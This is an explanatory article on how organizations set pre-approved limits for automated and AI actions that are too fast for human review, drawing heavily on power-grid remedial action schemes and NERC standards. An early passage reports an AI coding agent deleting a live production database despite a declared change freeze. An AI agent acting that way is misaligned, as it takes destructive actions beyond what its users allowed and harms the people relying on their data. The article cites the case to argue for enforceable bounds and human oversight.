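# Pre-authorized action envelopes for AI systems that act faster than humans can review

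## What an action envelope is, and the grid background needed to understand it

A pre-authorized action envelope is the set of actions a machine may take without a person reviewing each one, along with the conditions and limits people set beforehand. Organizations need one where harm can happen faster than a person can review it. Suppose that at three in the morning a company's security software detects a server sending customer records to an unfamiliar address. If the software must first wake an analyst, the records will be gone before the analyst logs in. If it may disconnect any machine without limits, one false alarm can take down the payroll system. The company can avoid both outcomes by setting limits in advance. For example, the software may disconnect a server whose outgoing traffic exceeds a stated threshold, but no more than three servers in an hour, never one that processes payments,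 and never for longer than an hour unless someone renews the block.

The phrase is new and comes from software security. Mohamed Chahine Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* used it in July 2026 for decisions such as quarantining a computer that is leaking data. An accountable person sets the envelope by deciding which kinds of action the machine may take at speed and how far it may go with each. The machine takes actions inside the envelope immediately, and people audit them afterwards. Actions outside it wait for approval. If one of these can't wait, the machine may not take it, and the organization accepts the harm of not acting.

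Ghanem also requires that the organization be able to undo the action within a time it can tolerate, and calls this the defining property of an action inside the envelope. This condition determines whether software may isolate the leaking server on its own. Ghanem would let software isolate a production machine without approval only where automatic restoration exists and someone has tested it. Otherwise, a person has to approve each isolation, however slow that is.

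A 2025 accident shows why the bounds have to be more than instructions. During a public trial of a coding platform built on an AI agent (an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools), the agent deleted a live production database even though its users had declared a freeze on changes. The vendor responded by separating development data from production data, improving rollback, and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Ghanem treats the separation and the guaranteed rollback as a minimal envelope.

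A policy paper from the same month, *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026), proposes nearly the same device, which it calls an "Autonomy Envelope", and describes the written document in more detail. The envelope lists the permitted responses, such as isolating part of a network or slowing traffic, and the equipment that the software must leave alone. It also sets a time limit after which each autonomous action ends unless a human renews it, and a safe mode for when sensors fail or the system's confidence drops. The paper pairs the envelope with an escalation threshold. The system must ask for authorization or fall back to reduced powers once it has run too long, its confidence is too low, or it predicts too much risk or too much effect on outsiders.

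Other 2026 papers use similar terms with different meanings. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) defines a "delegation envelope" as the subset of an agent's possible actions that passes four tests: semantic, evidentiary, procedural and institutional. The agent acts inside that subset, asks at its boundary, and escalates or abstains outside it. When the tests rely on a model's judgment, they yield only probabilities, so the agent needs more confidence that all four hold for more severe actions. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the "effective-authority envelope" contains only the standing limits, and each consequential request must also pass a second check. For example, an $8,000 order can satisfy every limit and still be on hold because its compliance clearance is still pending. The IETF internet draft *AgentEnvelope Authority and Legitimacy*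 (2026) uses the exact term "Action Envelope" for the complete permission input for a single capability.

### What an envelope is not

The person who sets an action envelope judges a whole class of cases, most of which have not happened yet. They have less information than someone who approves each action and sees the particular case. The organization accepts this because reviewing each action would mean that decisions come too late or that approvers click "yes" without looking.

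An action envelope also differs from a list of permissions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "action space" for everything an agent can reach: its tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. Such a list determines whether an agent may delete a computing job, but not how many it may delete, how quickly, or under what conditions. AI Engineer (2026), in an account of a conference talk, describes a cleanup agent that tried to remove computing workloads it had judged no longer useful. One step in its pipeline produced an empty result, which removed the filter, so the command matched every workload instead of the intended few. The agent deleted about 200 workloads in 90 seconds, along with work belonging to roughly 20 engineers. It was using its operator's credentials and did nothing the operator was forbidden to do, so a permission list would have allowed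 every deletion. A cap of ten deletions before a mandatory pause would have saved about 190 of the workloads.

Amounts also add up across actions that each look harmless. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organizations that deploy agents, therefore has the approver judge the envelope as a whole, including actions that run at the same time, the order of actions and the total exposure they create.

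An envelope differs from full autonomy in that people set the system's limits beforehand, watch it operate, and can stop it. When a system is fully autonomous, people learn what it did only afterward, if at all.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Engineers and policy writers classify these arrangements by the person's role. A person *in the loop* approves each action. A person *on the loop* sets limits beforehand, watches, and can stop the system. A person *out of the loop* gets at most a summary afterward. Ghanem expands this into five levels, adapted from an older model of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. The examples are also Ghanem's.

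| Level | What the machine does | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | May supply information | Perform the action | (none given) |
| L1, advisory | Proposes | Decide and act | Interpreting odd behavior in a control system whose picture of "normal" an attacker may have shaped |
| L2, approved autonomy (in the loop) | Prepares the action, and executes it once a person approves | Approve each action, forming a view before seeing the machine's recommendation | Merging generated code that touches authentication |
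| L3, bounded autonomy (on the loop) | Executes within a pre-authorized envelope | Set the envelope, veto or halt in real time, audit a sample afterwards | Blocking a source of traffic, with automatic expiry |
| L4, full autonomy (out of the loop) | Executes | Learn of it afterwards, or not at all | Removing duplicate security alerts |

Action envelopes are at L3. Ghanem thinks that most disputes about "human oversight" are really about whether the speaker means L2 or L3. This seems right, because a rule that requires oversight can mean either that a person must approve each action or that all actions must stay within a limit, and these require different staff and software. Ghanem reserves L4, which is less alarming than its name suggests, for work where mistakes do little harm and results are quick to undo, easy to check and hard for an attacker to influence.

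The choice among levels depends on five criteria: consequence, reversibility, time-criticality, verifiability and adversarial exposure. Of these, time-criticality contributes most to the need for envelopes. Ghanem measures it by comparing the decision window (the time between when a problem can be detected and when it is too late to act) with the time a competent person needs for review. If the decision window is shorter, L2 is not possible, and the organization can either draw an envelope or leave the action unautomated.

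Organizations also move from one level to the next without deciding to. Reviewers stop checking a system that is usually right, and managers remove an approval step that has become the bottleneck. A person who began in the loop ends up on the loop and then out of the loop, and nobody sets limits to replace the lost approvals. An L3 system that came about this way has no envelope, even if its owners say it does.

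Ghanem distinguishes an operator, who approves or performs individual actions, from a supervisor, who monitors the running system and can halt it, and an accountable owner, who answers for the results. The paper is inconsistent about which of them defines the envelope. Its table of levels assigns this to the accountable owner, but its description of the roles has the supervisor define and tune envelopes within policy. Ghanem's level numbers also don't always match those on other scales. The *AI-GRACE* scale also runs from 0 to 4 and agrees closely with Ghanem's at levels 2 and 3, but its level 4 stays bounded and supervised, so a "level 4" agent on that scale would not count as L4 on Ghanem's.

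### How a power grid keeps its balance

Electric grids have run on pre-approved automatic actions for decades because the physics of electricity requires them. Electricity is hard to store in large amounts, so power stations must generate it at the moment customers use it. FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), a staff guide from the US energy regulator, compares the grid to a tank of water, with generation flowing in, customers' demand (the "load") flowing out, and the water level standing for frequency. In North America, frequency should stay at 60 hertz, or 60 cycles of alternating current a second. It drops when generation falls short of load and rises when generation exceeds load. Large swings can damage turbines.

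If a large generator in Kentucky fails, frequency dips from Miami to Toronto. The spinning mass of the other turbines slows the fall, and devices called governors open the steam valves to raise output. All of this happens in a fraction of a second, before any operator can act. If frequency keeps falling and gets very low, automatic equipment disconnects blocks of customers to keep the rest of the system running, which engineers call under-frequency load shedding.

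Faults on single pieces of equipment get similar treatment. A protective relay measures current, voltage or frequency and opens a circuit breaker when the reading crosses a set value, for instance because a tree has touched a line. Many relays then close the breaker again after a preset delay, assuming the fault was brief, and leave the line disconnected only if the fault is still there. Backup relays act if the first relays haven't cleared the fault within a set time, and they usually disconnect a larger part of the network.

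People do their work before and after the automatic equipment acts. Planners study contingencies, meaning the loss of a line, generator or other element. Under the "N-1 criterion", operators run the grid so that losing its single most important element at any moment would not push the rest past emergency limits. After a loss, they have at most 30 minutes to return the grid to a state in which it could survive another, which is long enough for people to act. The automatic equipment is there to keep the grid working until those 30 minutes begin.

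The main fear is a cascade. Power flows along every available path, so when one line opens, its load shifts at once to the others. If they were already close to their limits, they overload, their relays open them too, and the load shifts again. ps-wiki's *Cascading* reproduces NERC's official definition, an "uncontrolled successive loss of System Elements" that spreads beyond the area that studies had marked out in advance. In August 2003, a cascade that began in Ohio cut off power to an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Each relay in a cascade may work exactly as its engineers intended, so a local rule for a fast action needs to be checked against the whole system.

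### Who writes and enforces the rules

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a not-for-profit organization that writes and enforces reliability standards for the North American grid. Utilities founded its predecessor as a voluntary council after the Northeast blackout of 1965. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) is the US agency that must approve the standards before they become binding. It can send a standard back or order a new one, but it cannot write one itself. The standards became mandatory only in 2007, after Congress responded to the 2003 blackout. Reliability coordinators have the highest operating authority over the grid in a wide area, both in real time and in planning for the next day.

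### The grid's own envelopes

The grid mechanism most similar to an action envelope is the remedial action scheme (RAS), formerly also called a special protection system. According to FERC's *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017), a RAS detects predetermined conditions and automatically corrects them, for example by tripping generators, disconnecting load or reconfiguring the network. Unlike an ordinary relay, which removes the element that has failed, a RAS can shut down working equipment to protect the rest of the grid. This makes the decision to install one much more contentious, and a reliability coordinator must review each new scheme before it enters service. NERC's *Special Protection Systems (SPS) and Remedial Action Schemes (RAS)* (2013) gives regional counts for 2011 that add up to 462 schemes, 192 of them in the West. Utilities installed some because operators could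 not have responded fast enough, and others because a scheme costs less than a new transmission line.

The Jim Bridger coal plant in Wyoming, which sends power west over a handful of high-voltage lines, has needed a remedial action scheme (RAS) since its construction in the early 1970s. If one of those lines fails while they are carrying their full permitted load, the plant must cut generation almost at once or the wider system becomes unstable. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2021) found in *Upgrading PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS to Include Wind Generation* that for some critical faults the scheme must disconnect coal units within five cycles, about 83 milliseconds. Planners worked out every response beforehand from studies of defined system conditions. They also limited the scheme to disconnecting no more than two of the four coal units and no more than 627 megawatts of wind power in one pass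 of its control program. If the scheme fails completely, the plant must cut its output to 1,300 megawatts.

Grid practice has every part of Ghanem's definition except easy reversal. A quarantined server can be back in service within minutes, but a steam plant can take up to several hours to start, according to FERC, and restoring power after load shedding does not undo the outage for customers. Grid engineers accept actions that they can reverse only slowly or with some loss, and rely instead on advance study and hard caps. Ghanem's framework covers only software security, and Ghanem writes that physical systems, where undoing an action is often impossible, would need separate treatment.

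The grid practice is also far older than the phrase "action envelope". Anderson and LeReverend (1996), reporting on an international survey of experience with these schemes, already used "preplanned remedial action" to describe them, and warned that a scheme's failure could cause grave and expensive disturbances. The new literature overlaps with the older practice in a scenario from Yazdinejad and colleagues, where AI-assisted software defends the computer network of an electrical substation. The software may isolate network segments and block traffic, but it needs human authorization to change the logic of the protection relays, which carry out the grid's own pre-approved actions.

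## How engineers decide that an action cannot wait for a person

Engineers apply the same time test as Ghanem, but they divide the operator's time into the time needed to notice a problem, diagnose it, choose a response and carry it out. When the total is longer than the decision window, they can automate the response, accept the damage, or change the equipment to lengthen the window.

### The time test

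The nuclear industry has a detailed written version of this test. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant damaged the cables of safety equipment and of its backups at the same time, and US regulators later required plants to separate such cables with barriers or distance. Some plants relied instead on workers who would walk out into the plant during a fire and operate equipment by hand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to decide when that was acceptable, and its 2007 guidance distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if a demonstration shows that a crew can diagnose the problem and finish the job in the time available. It is reliable only if the crew also has time to spare for things a demonstration can't reproduce, such as a locked door, a stiff handwheel, smoke, or a worker who copes badly with a breathing mask. The full condition is therefore:

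decision window > time to notice + diagnose + decide + act + margin

If the window is several hours and the job is simple, the NRC expects only a short justification. If it is tens of minutes at most and the job is complicated, the agency acknowledges that its criteria may not settle the matter. A related US nuclear standard, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), sets requirements for deciding whether an operator may take a safety action or the plant needs automatic protection or a redesign. It also covers design changes that make automatic protection unnecessary.

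Grid operators apply the same comparison to overloaded lines. A line can carry more than its normal rating for a while before it sags dangerously or suffers damage, so its owner also sets higher ratings for limited periods. NERC's *System Operating Limit Definition and Exceedance Clarification* describes a line with a normal rating of 800 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a measure of power flow), a four-hour rating of 900 and a 15-minute rating of 950. The line is carrying 500, but a simulation shows that losing another part of the grid would immediately push it to 925. Operators would then have 15 minutes to bring the flow down.

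They may leave things as they are only if they have a plan they could complete within those 15 minutes. Otherwise they have to act now, before anything fails, by rerouting power or changing which plants generate (called "redispatch") until the simulated flow is below 900. If the simulation shows 975, which is above the line's highest rating, no plan for acting afterwards is good enough.

Since April 2024, NERC's *System Operating Limits Methodology for the Operations Horizon* has required that operators use a short-term rating only if they could finish returning the flow to normal before that rating expires. A plan that takes 20 minutes therefore fails against a 15-minute rating, even if the operators start immediately. NERC gives no standard figure for how fast operators work.

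### How long each response takes

The table lists grid responses roughly from fastest to slowest. The shortest times come from Shah and colleagues' simulations of the Jim Bridger coal plant. The load-shedding time comes from *Technical background for the Low Frequency Demand Disconnection requirements* (2014), a study by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The generator and transformer times are typical values from *Load Shedding for Utility and Industrial Power System Reliability*, a paper by the relay manufacturer Basler.

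| Response | Time | Who or what acts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing a severe short circuit near Jim Bridger before the system becomes unstable | 4 to 6 cycles (67 to 100 milliseconds) | Protective relays and breakers | Shah and colleagues |
| Disconnecting generation after the worst line faults there | 5 cycles for coal units, 8 for wind farms (83 and 133 milliseconds) | Remedial action scheme | Shah and colleagues |
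| Disconnecting customers once frequency passes a set value | 150 milliseconds advised, 300 at most | Under-frequency relays | ENTSO-E |
| Strengthening a generator's magnetic field to support voltage | 1 to 5 seconds | Voltage regulator | Basler |
| Raising a turbine's output | 5 seconds to tens of seconds, but minutes or longer at some hydro and steam plants | Governor | Basler |
| Adjusting transformers to restore customers' voltage | 30 seconds to 1 minute | Automatic tap changers | Basler |
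| Relieving an overloaded line | 15 minutes to 4 hours | Operators, mostly by redispatch | NERC |

Engineers automate nearly every action that has to happen within a minute and leave to people those that can wait 15 minutes. Problems that develop over a few minutes are harder to assign, because operators have time to act but may not realize they need to.

Basler describes a hypothetical region that is importing power when it loses two lines that share a set of towers. Voltage sags, which reduces demand a little, and from the control room the system seems to have survived. A minute later the tap changers restore customers' voltage, and demand climbs back. After two minutes a generator that has been supporting the voltage reaches the limit of what it can sustain and cuts back. Then a relay opens the last heavily loaded line, leaving the region disconnected from its neighbors with too little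 generation. Operators had several minutes to disconnect some customers by hand, but they would have needed to know that the generator was near its limit, or to have seen a planning study that warned about this combination of outages. Engineers who counted only the switching time would have wrongly decided that the action could wait for a person.

Noticing a danger can also take longer than acting on it. NERC requires operators to assess the whole system at least every 30 minutes, so a danger that appears only in these simulations could exist for almost half an hour before anyone learns of it.

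### Load shedding, worked through

Under-frequency load shedding is well past the point where a person could help, and the arithmetic is short. Suppose part of the grid breaks away from the rest with less generation than load. The missing energy comes out of the spinning generators, which slow down. Engineers describe this store of energy with the inertia constant H, which is the energy in the rotating machines divided by their rated power. In other words, H is the number of seconds for which the machines could supply their full output from their spin alone. Frequency at first falls at this rate:

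rate of fall = f0 × deficit / (2H)

Here f0 is the normal frequency and the deficit is the missing power as a share of generation. The formula has a factor of 2 because the energy depends on the square of the speed, so losing 1% of speed releases about 2% of the energy.

With a normal frequency of 60 Hz, a deficit of 20% and an H of 4 seconds, frequency falls at 60 × 0.20 / 8, or 1.5 Hz per second, and reaches 58.4 Hz in about 1.1 seconds. The time depends on what kinds of machines are running. Basler gives typical H values of 2 to 5 seconds for hydro plants and 3 to 10 for steam turbines, with newer, lighter machines toward the low end. Frequency reaches 58.4 Hz in 0.8 seconds at an H of 3, and in 2.7 seconds at an H of 10.

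The formula leaves out governors and load damping, the tendency of motors and some other equipment to draw less power at lower frequency. Governors make little difference here because turbines barely change their output in the first second. Load damping has a larger effect. Basler calculates that with a 10% deficit and an H of 3 seconds, frequency falls to 58 Hz in 2.0 seconds under the simple formula. Allowing for the changes in load and generator output as frequency falls, it takes 2.81 seconds, which gives an operator less than one extra second.

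The binding rules assume a worst case. NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* requires planners to design for a generation shortage of up to 25% in each area that might break away, and to simulate this shortage at least every five years. In each simulation, frequency must stay above a specified curve for 60 seconds or until it settles between 59.3 and 60.7 Hz. NERC measures the 25% against load, while the formula above uses generation, so an area with 100 units of load and 75 of generation has a deficit of a third in the formula. With an H of 4 seconds and the remaining generators at full output, frequency would fall by 2.5 Hz per second and pass 58.4 Hz in about 0.6 seconds.

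SERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding Requirements*, a regional standard for the southeastern United States, adds limits on the relay settings:

- Planners must use at least three frequency set points and be able to disconnect at least 30% of peak demand.
- The highest set point must be between 59.3 and 59.6 Hz.
- The lowest may not be below 58.2 Hz, and relays covering at least 30% of peak demand must be set at 58.4 Hz or higher.
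- Set points must be 0.2 to 0.5 Hz apart.
- Each relay must wait at least 0.1 seconds before it trips.

Suppose a planner sets relays to disconnect 10% of load at each of three frequencies, 59.5, 59.0 and 58.5 Hz, all with the minimum delay. The area has 100 units of generation and 120 of load. Frequency falls at 1.5 Hz per second and reaches 59.5 Hz after a third of a second. A tenth of a second later, at 59.35 Hz, the relays disconnect 12 units of load. This leaves a deficit of 8 units, so the fall slows to 0.6 Hz per second. Frequency reaches 59.0 Hz about one second after the start, and at 58.94 Hz the relays disconnect another 12 units. Generation now exceeds load by 4 units and frequency starts to climb, so the relays at 58.5 Hz never act. All of this takes 1.1 seconds, not counting the time the breakers need to open.

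Planners use steps because a relay in a substation measures frequency, not the size of the shortage. If the steps are too large, the relays disconnect too many customers and frequency overshoots, which can cause more generators to disconnect. ENTSO-E simulated 15 designs for continental Europe. One design, with four steps of 12.5% each, always left the final frequency too high at peak load. The study recommended six to ten steps of no more than 10% each. It also put the highest set point at 49.0 Hz, one hertz below Europe's normal 50, so that generators' reserves have a chance to restore the frequency before any customer loses power.

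### Why the relays wait a tenth of a second

When frequency is falling at 1.5 Hz per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds lets it fall another 0.15 Hz. SERC still requires the delay, which is useful because relays can misread frequency. Basler explains that a relay usually calculates frequency by timing when the voltage wave passes through zero. A nearby short circuit distorts the wave and can spoil the measurement for a cycle or two. The 0.1-second delay lasts six cycles, which is long enough to outlast the disturbance.

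A short delay does not filter out every false reading. After a disturbance, generators in different places speed up and slow down relative to one another, so the frequency at one substation can dip while the average holds steady. In one of Basler's examples, a swing of half a hertz keeps the reading below a 59.75 Hz set point for a third of a second in every swing. A delay long enough to outlast these dips would use up much of the decision window, so engineers choose lower set points instead, rarely above 59.5 Hz.

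Motors can also cause a relay to trip when it shouldn't. When a substation loses its supply, the motors connected to it keep turning for a moment and produce a voltage whose frequency drops quickly. A relay that trips on this falling frequency will leave the substation dark even after the line comes back. Engineers prevent this by blocking the relay when voltage is low.

An operator would check a suspect reading against a second instrument. A relay that must act within a fraction of a second has little time for such checks, so engineers have to work out the likely false readings in advance and build in a delay, a lower set point or a block for each.

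### Urgency that engineers choose

Once an area is short of generation, no one can choose how fast its frequency falls. Many remedial action schemes, by contrast, need to be fast because someone decided to load transmission lines more heavily than would be safe without the schemes.

*Making Full Use of Transmission Capacity* (Levitt, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), a consultants' presentation to FERC staff, illustrates this with a customer that draws 1,000 megawatts (MW) over two lines, each able to carry 500. If one line fails, the other suddenly has to carry twice its limit, and it trips too. The conventional solution is to add a third line. Each line then carries 333 MW, and if one fails, the other two carry 500 each, within their limits. The alternative is to keep two lines, run both full, and install a scheme that cuts the customer's demand by 500 MW as soon as either fails.

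With three lines, no one has to do anything quickly after a failure. An owner who builds only two saves the cost of a line but depends on the scheme to act automatically before the overload trips the surviving line.

The same choice exists in software. A company can let software disconnect a server that is leaking data, and it can also limit how fast any server sends data out. The limit slows legitimate work but gives an analyst more time to investigate. An organization that applies the time test only to its existing system will miss this option.

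### Jim Bridger without its scheme

Engineers can plan for the slower option in advance, as they did at the Jim Bridger plant. The lines running west from the plant have a combined limit of 2,400 MW, shared by coal power from the plant and wind power from eastern Wyoming. Operators can use the full 2,400 MW only while the remedial action scheme works. Without the scheme, the plant drops to 1,300 MW.

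Cutting output does not give operators time to respond to a fault themselves. Shah and colleagues simulated a severe short circuit at the plant that takes out one of its main lines, without help from the scheme. With the plant above 90% of full output, relays had to clear the fault within four cycles. Below 50%, they had six. The extra two cycles give the relays another thirtieth of a second, which is too short for a person to respond. The slower mode instead lets people do their part beforehand, by reducing output while nothing is wrong. Reducing output also doesn't protect against every fault. The simulations seem to show that if two major lines are lost at once, the system misses western reliability requirements without the scheme, whatever the plant's output.

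Even the scheme's own controllers have no time to calculate a response after a fault, so they do it in advance. Every 200 milliseconds, they recalculate their thresholds for up to 64 possible events and use them to determine how much generation they would have to disconnect for each one. The coefficients in these calculations differ by season.

The fallback works only if operators know that the scheme is out of service. In its operating guide, the Texas grid operator ERCOT (2023) requires the owner of any scheme to notify it immediately when the scheme goes out of service and again when it returns. ERCOT adjusts the limits on the grid to match.

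### The arguments for and against

The main argument for using the margin is that a scheme costs less than a new line and is much faster to install. Levitt and colleagues cite an analysis by California's grid operator, which found that schemes there allowed 21,000 MW of new renewable generation to connect. That figure does not account for any wrong or missed operations. AEMO's *Remedial Action Scheme Guidelines* report that the number of schemes is also growing in Australia's national electricity market.

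Levitt and colleagues make a better argument with their example of a maintenance season. Three 500 MW lines serve the 1,000 MW customer, and one of them is out for several weeks of work. If another fails, only 500 MW of capacity is left. The utility could build a fourth line. It could ask the customer to give up 500 MW for the whole season in case a second line fails. Or it could arm a scheme for those weeks that cuts the 500 MW only if that happens. Asking in advance, the slower option, takes half the customer's power for weeks, while the scheme takes it only in the unlikely event of a second failure. The scheme stays disarmed for the rest of the year, when three lines are enough.

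Objections to special protection schemes come largely from the people who run the power system. In *An operations view of special protection systems* (1988), staff who operated major power systems warned that the spread of these schemes was making their work much more complex. They had trouble keeping the documentation in order and worried about reliability and the need for backups. Each scheme changes what the grid will do after a failure, so to predict the result, an operator has to know which schemes are armed and how they might affect one another. Levitt and colleagues favor wider use, but they accept that complexity limits how many schemes are manageable on a grid, and that greater dependence on them may require more staff and better tools. They advise keeping schemes in separate areas to prevent strong interactions.

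Some operators have paid to restore their margin. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, had relied since 1987 on a scheme to keep the system stable around a group of power plants at Artificial Island, New Jersey. In 2015 it recommended $275 million of transmission upgrades, including a new line under the Delaware River, to make the scheme unnecessary. The line was ready in 2020.

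Other regions have rules that limit the trade. ERCOT approves a new scheme only when its market tools can't solve the problem, and the proposal must identify the transmission project or other measure that will eventually address it. When ERCOT writes plans for overloads, it first tries to use the lines' 15-minute ratings, so that people handle the overload when they can act fast enough. But the 2023 guide contains a pending change that would allow schemes meant to let certain generators deliver more power. In the central United States, the Southwest Power Pool allows long-term schemes but caps them at 200 MW of disconnected load and 600 MW of disconnected generation, according to Levitt and colleagues.

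The objection about dependence seems to me the stronger one, though it bears more on how much margin to give up than on whether to give up any. A grid that has a scheme instead of a spare line can be worse off than a grid with the line if the scheme fails when it is needed. Jim Bridger's owners can accept that risk because they know what output to fall back to. A scheme would be harder to defend if its owners could not afford to run without it, since they would be under pressure to keep operating at full power while it was broken.

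NERC also bars reliability coordinators from counting on under-frequency load shedding when they set the stability limits for daily operation. They may take remedial action schemes into account, as long as they describe the allowed uses. If they could also count on load shedding, operators would load the grid up to the point where only disconnecting customers kept it stable, and nothing would be left for failures that the planners had not foreseen.

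## How an automatic grid action is specified and approved in advance

Before a remedial action scheme (RAS) enters service in North America, its owner must write down when it may act and what it may do, and an outside reviewer must approve it. NERC's standard *Remedial Action Schemes* (PRC-012-2) sets these rules. It took effect in the United States on January 1, 2021, and appears to still be the current version.

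The standard doesn't cover every fast automatic action. NERC's definition of a RAS excludes 14 kinds of equipment, including relays that isolate faults, governors on generators, and load-shedding relays that each act on their own frequency reading. A load-shedding system with one central controller usually counts as a RAS.

### The parts of a scheme

Planners start by studying how the grid behaves after a failure. The *Remedial Action Scheme Design Guide* (2022) from WECC, the council that oversees reliability on the western grid, lists what these studies should determine: the conditions that arm the automatic scheme, the events that trigger it, the least and the most it may do, how quickly it must act, and any harm it could cause elsewhere.

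NERC illustrates a simple scheme with a power plant that reaches its customers over two lines, neither of which can carry the plant's full output alone. Suppose the plant has eight units of 100 MW each, for a total of 800 MW, and each line can carry 500 MW. (NERC gives no figures, so these are invented.)

**Arming.** When the plant produces 500 MW or less, either line can carry all of its output, so losing one does no harm. The scheme can then stay disarmed, which prevents a false signal from disconnecting anything. Above 500 MW, the scheme must be armed. WECC accepts both automatic arming and arming by a dispatcher. A dispatcher who arms the scheme by hand needs a written procedure or a computer's recommendation, and can override the scheme's choice of what to disconnect. Some schemes have no arming step because they look for a sudden change in the grid and are always ready to respond to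 it.

The controller has to detect when a line has opened at either end. It often relies on a small switch inside the circuit breaker that moves when the breaker does. This signal can be wrong during routine maintenance, when a crew may isolate a breaker from the grid and then close it. The switch then indicates a closed breaker, although no power can flow through it. Engineers therefore add a second switch for workers to set during maintenance. But a worker who sets it wrongly can trigger the scheme, so WECC suggests also checking whether current has stopped.

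Current alone does not always show whether a line is disconnected, because a short line, or one whose flow sometimes reverses, may carry almost no current in normal service. When time is very short, engineers can use the relay's command to open the breaker as the signal. It arrives 17 to 80 milliseconds sooner than confirmation that the breaker has moved. They usually need another signal as well, because the breaker may fail to open.

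The controller's logic matches each event and arming level to an action. At the plant, if either line opens while output is above 500 MW, the controller reduces output to what the other line can carry. WECC distinguishes schemes that act as soon as they detect an event from schemes that measure how the grid responds and add more action in steps. The second kind can fit its response to the actual disturbance, but it is usually too slow to prevent instability after a severe one. The fastest schemes depend most on the planners' studies because they act without checking whether the grid is behaving as the planners predicted.

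**Amount.** If the plant loses a line at full output, it has to shed at least 300 MW, or three units. There is also a maximum, because disconnecting too many customers can push voltage too high, and disconnecting too much generation can pull frequency down until relays elsewhere start to cut off customers. WECC therefore advises against disconnecting more generation than the western grid's plans allow it to lose at once, unless the scheme also disconnects a matching amount of load. Between these limits, designers add a margin for equipment failure. A scheme set to trip four units instead of three still sheds 300 MW if one fails to trip.

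**Timing.** The time limit runs from detection to the finished action, including the time to send messages between sites. The plant faces an overload, which allows more time than instability does, so its scheme might be able to lower output gradually instead of tripping units.

### What happens when someone taps a line

In NERC's example, after the scheme enters service, a utility taps one of the two lines to supply a new customer. The tap splits that line into two lines that meet at a new substation, so three lines can fail instead of two.

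Suppose the new customer uses 150 MW. If the line between the substation and the city fails, the plant can still send 500 MW to the city over the untapped line and 150 MW to the new customer. It then needs to shed only 150 MW.

| Line that fails | Output above which the scheme must be armed | Minimum cut at full output |
|---|---|---|
| Either line, before the tap | 500 MW | 300 MW |
| Untapped line | 500 MW | 300 MW |
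| Plant to new substation | 500 MW | 300 MW |
| New substation to city | 650 MW | 150 MW |

The 650 MW figure holds only while the new customer is using 150 MW. If the customer uses less at night, the scheme would have to arm at a lower output.

The existing scheme receives signals from the plant and the city but not from the new substation, so the controller may not detect a breaker opening there. The owner has to add two signals and rewrite the logic so that the controller can identify which of the three lines has failed. NERC counts this as a "functional modification", so the revised scheme needs a new review before the owner may use it.

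In this example, the approved logic became wrong because the grid around it changed, although nobody modified the scheme or the plant. The owner will learn of this in time only if whoever plans the tap checks which schemes depend on the line.

### The nine requirements

PRC-012-2 has nine requirements, numbered R1 to R9. The planning coordinator in R4 is the organization that studies the future grid in a region.

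| | Who acts | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Owner | Submit the design and studies for review | Before starting, modifying or retiring a scheme |
| R2 | Reliability coordinator | Review them and reply in writing | Four months, or an agreed schedule |
| R3 | Owner | Resolve every reliability issue and obtain approval | Before the change takes effect |
| R4 | Planning coordinator | Evaluate the scheme again on the current grid | Every five years |
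| R5 | Owner | Analyze each operation and each failure to operate | 120 days, or an agreed schedule |
| R6 | Owner | Submit a plan to correct any deficiency | Six months |
| R7 | Owner | Carry out the plan and report changes to it | The plan's own timetable |
| R8 | Owner | Test the scheme | Every six years, or twelve for limited-impact schemes |
| R9 | Reliability coordinator | Update a register of schemes | Every twelve months |

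In the R1 file, the owner has to list the events the scheme responds to and what it will do about each, and summarize the studies behind the design, including their dates and the grid conditions they assumed. The file also covers the equipment, the settings, the test procedure and planned changes to the grid.

The owner must also show that the scheme will not interfere with other automatic equipment. For example, reconfiguring the grid changes how much current flows in a later short circuit. Nearby relays use that current to detect a fault, so their settings may no longer be right.

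The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the transmission grid in the Pacific Northwest, objected to the four months in R2. It told FERC that western reviewers finished in two weeks and that an extra 14 weeks would delay its projects, and it asked for a limit of four weeks. FERC kept the four months because it wanted one period for the whole continent, and pointed out that an owner and a reviewer can agree on a different schedule.

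NERC set no deadline for the owner to resolve issues under R3, because the owner can't use the scheme until they are resolved. The owner and the reliability coordinator may disagree about how to fix a problem, but the coordinator decides.

### Why the owner does not review its own scheme

NERC gives two reasons for choosing the reliability coordinator as reviewer. The coordinator sees a wider area than anyone else involved, including neighboring areas, so it is best placed to notice that two schemes will interact. It is also less likely to have a stake in the scheme. An owner may install a scheme to save money or sell more power, and may not notice a risk that falls on someone else's part of the grid. The owner's planners may also have business ties to it. Other organizations can join the review if the coordinator asks them to, but they can't vote.

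A coordinator may not have all the expertise it needs, so NERC recommends a panel of specialists in planning, operations, protection, telecommunications and equipment. The West already had such a panel, and under WECC's *Western Interconnection RAS Review* (2019) it stayed on as an adviser when the coordinators took over the authority to approve schemes. The panel typically meets in person three times a year. It can hold a closed meeting by a two-thirds vote, because a useful review requires details that would also help an attacker.

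Every affected coordinator must approve a scheme that crosses a boundary. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, objected that this would make oversight difficult and lead to duplicated work. FERC approved the standard anyway, noting that other grid operators didn't share the concern.

Before this standard, the continent-wide rules required owners to keep evidence that someone had reviewed a scheme, but left the review to regional organizations. FERC declined to approve an earlier version in 2007 because NERC had not submitted the regional procedures that version relied on. A common procedure became binding only in 2021. FERC estimated that the paperwork would take about 117,000 hours a year across the United States and cost $6.5 million.

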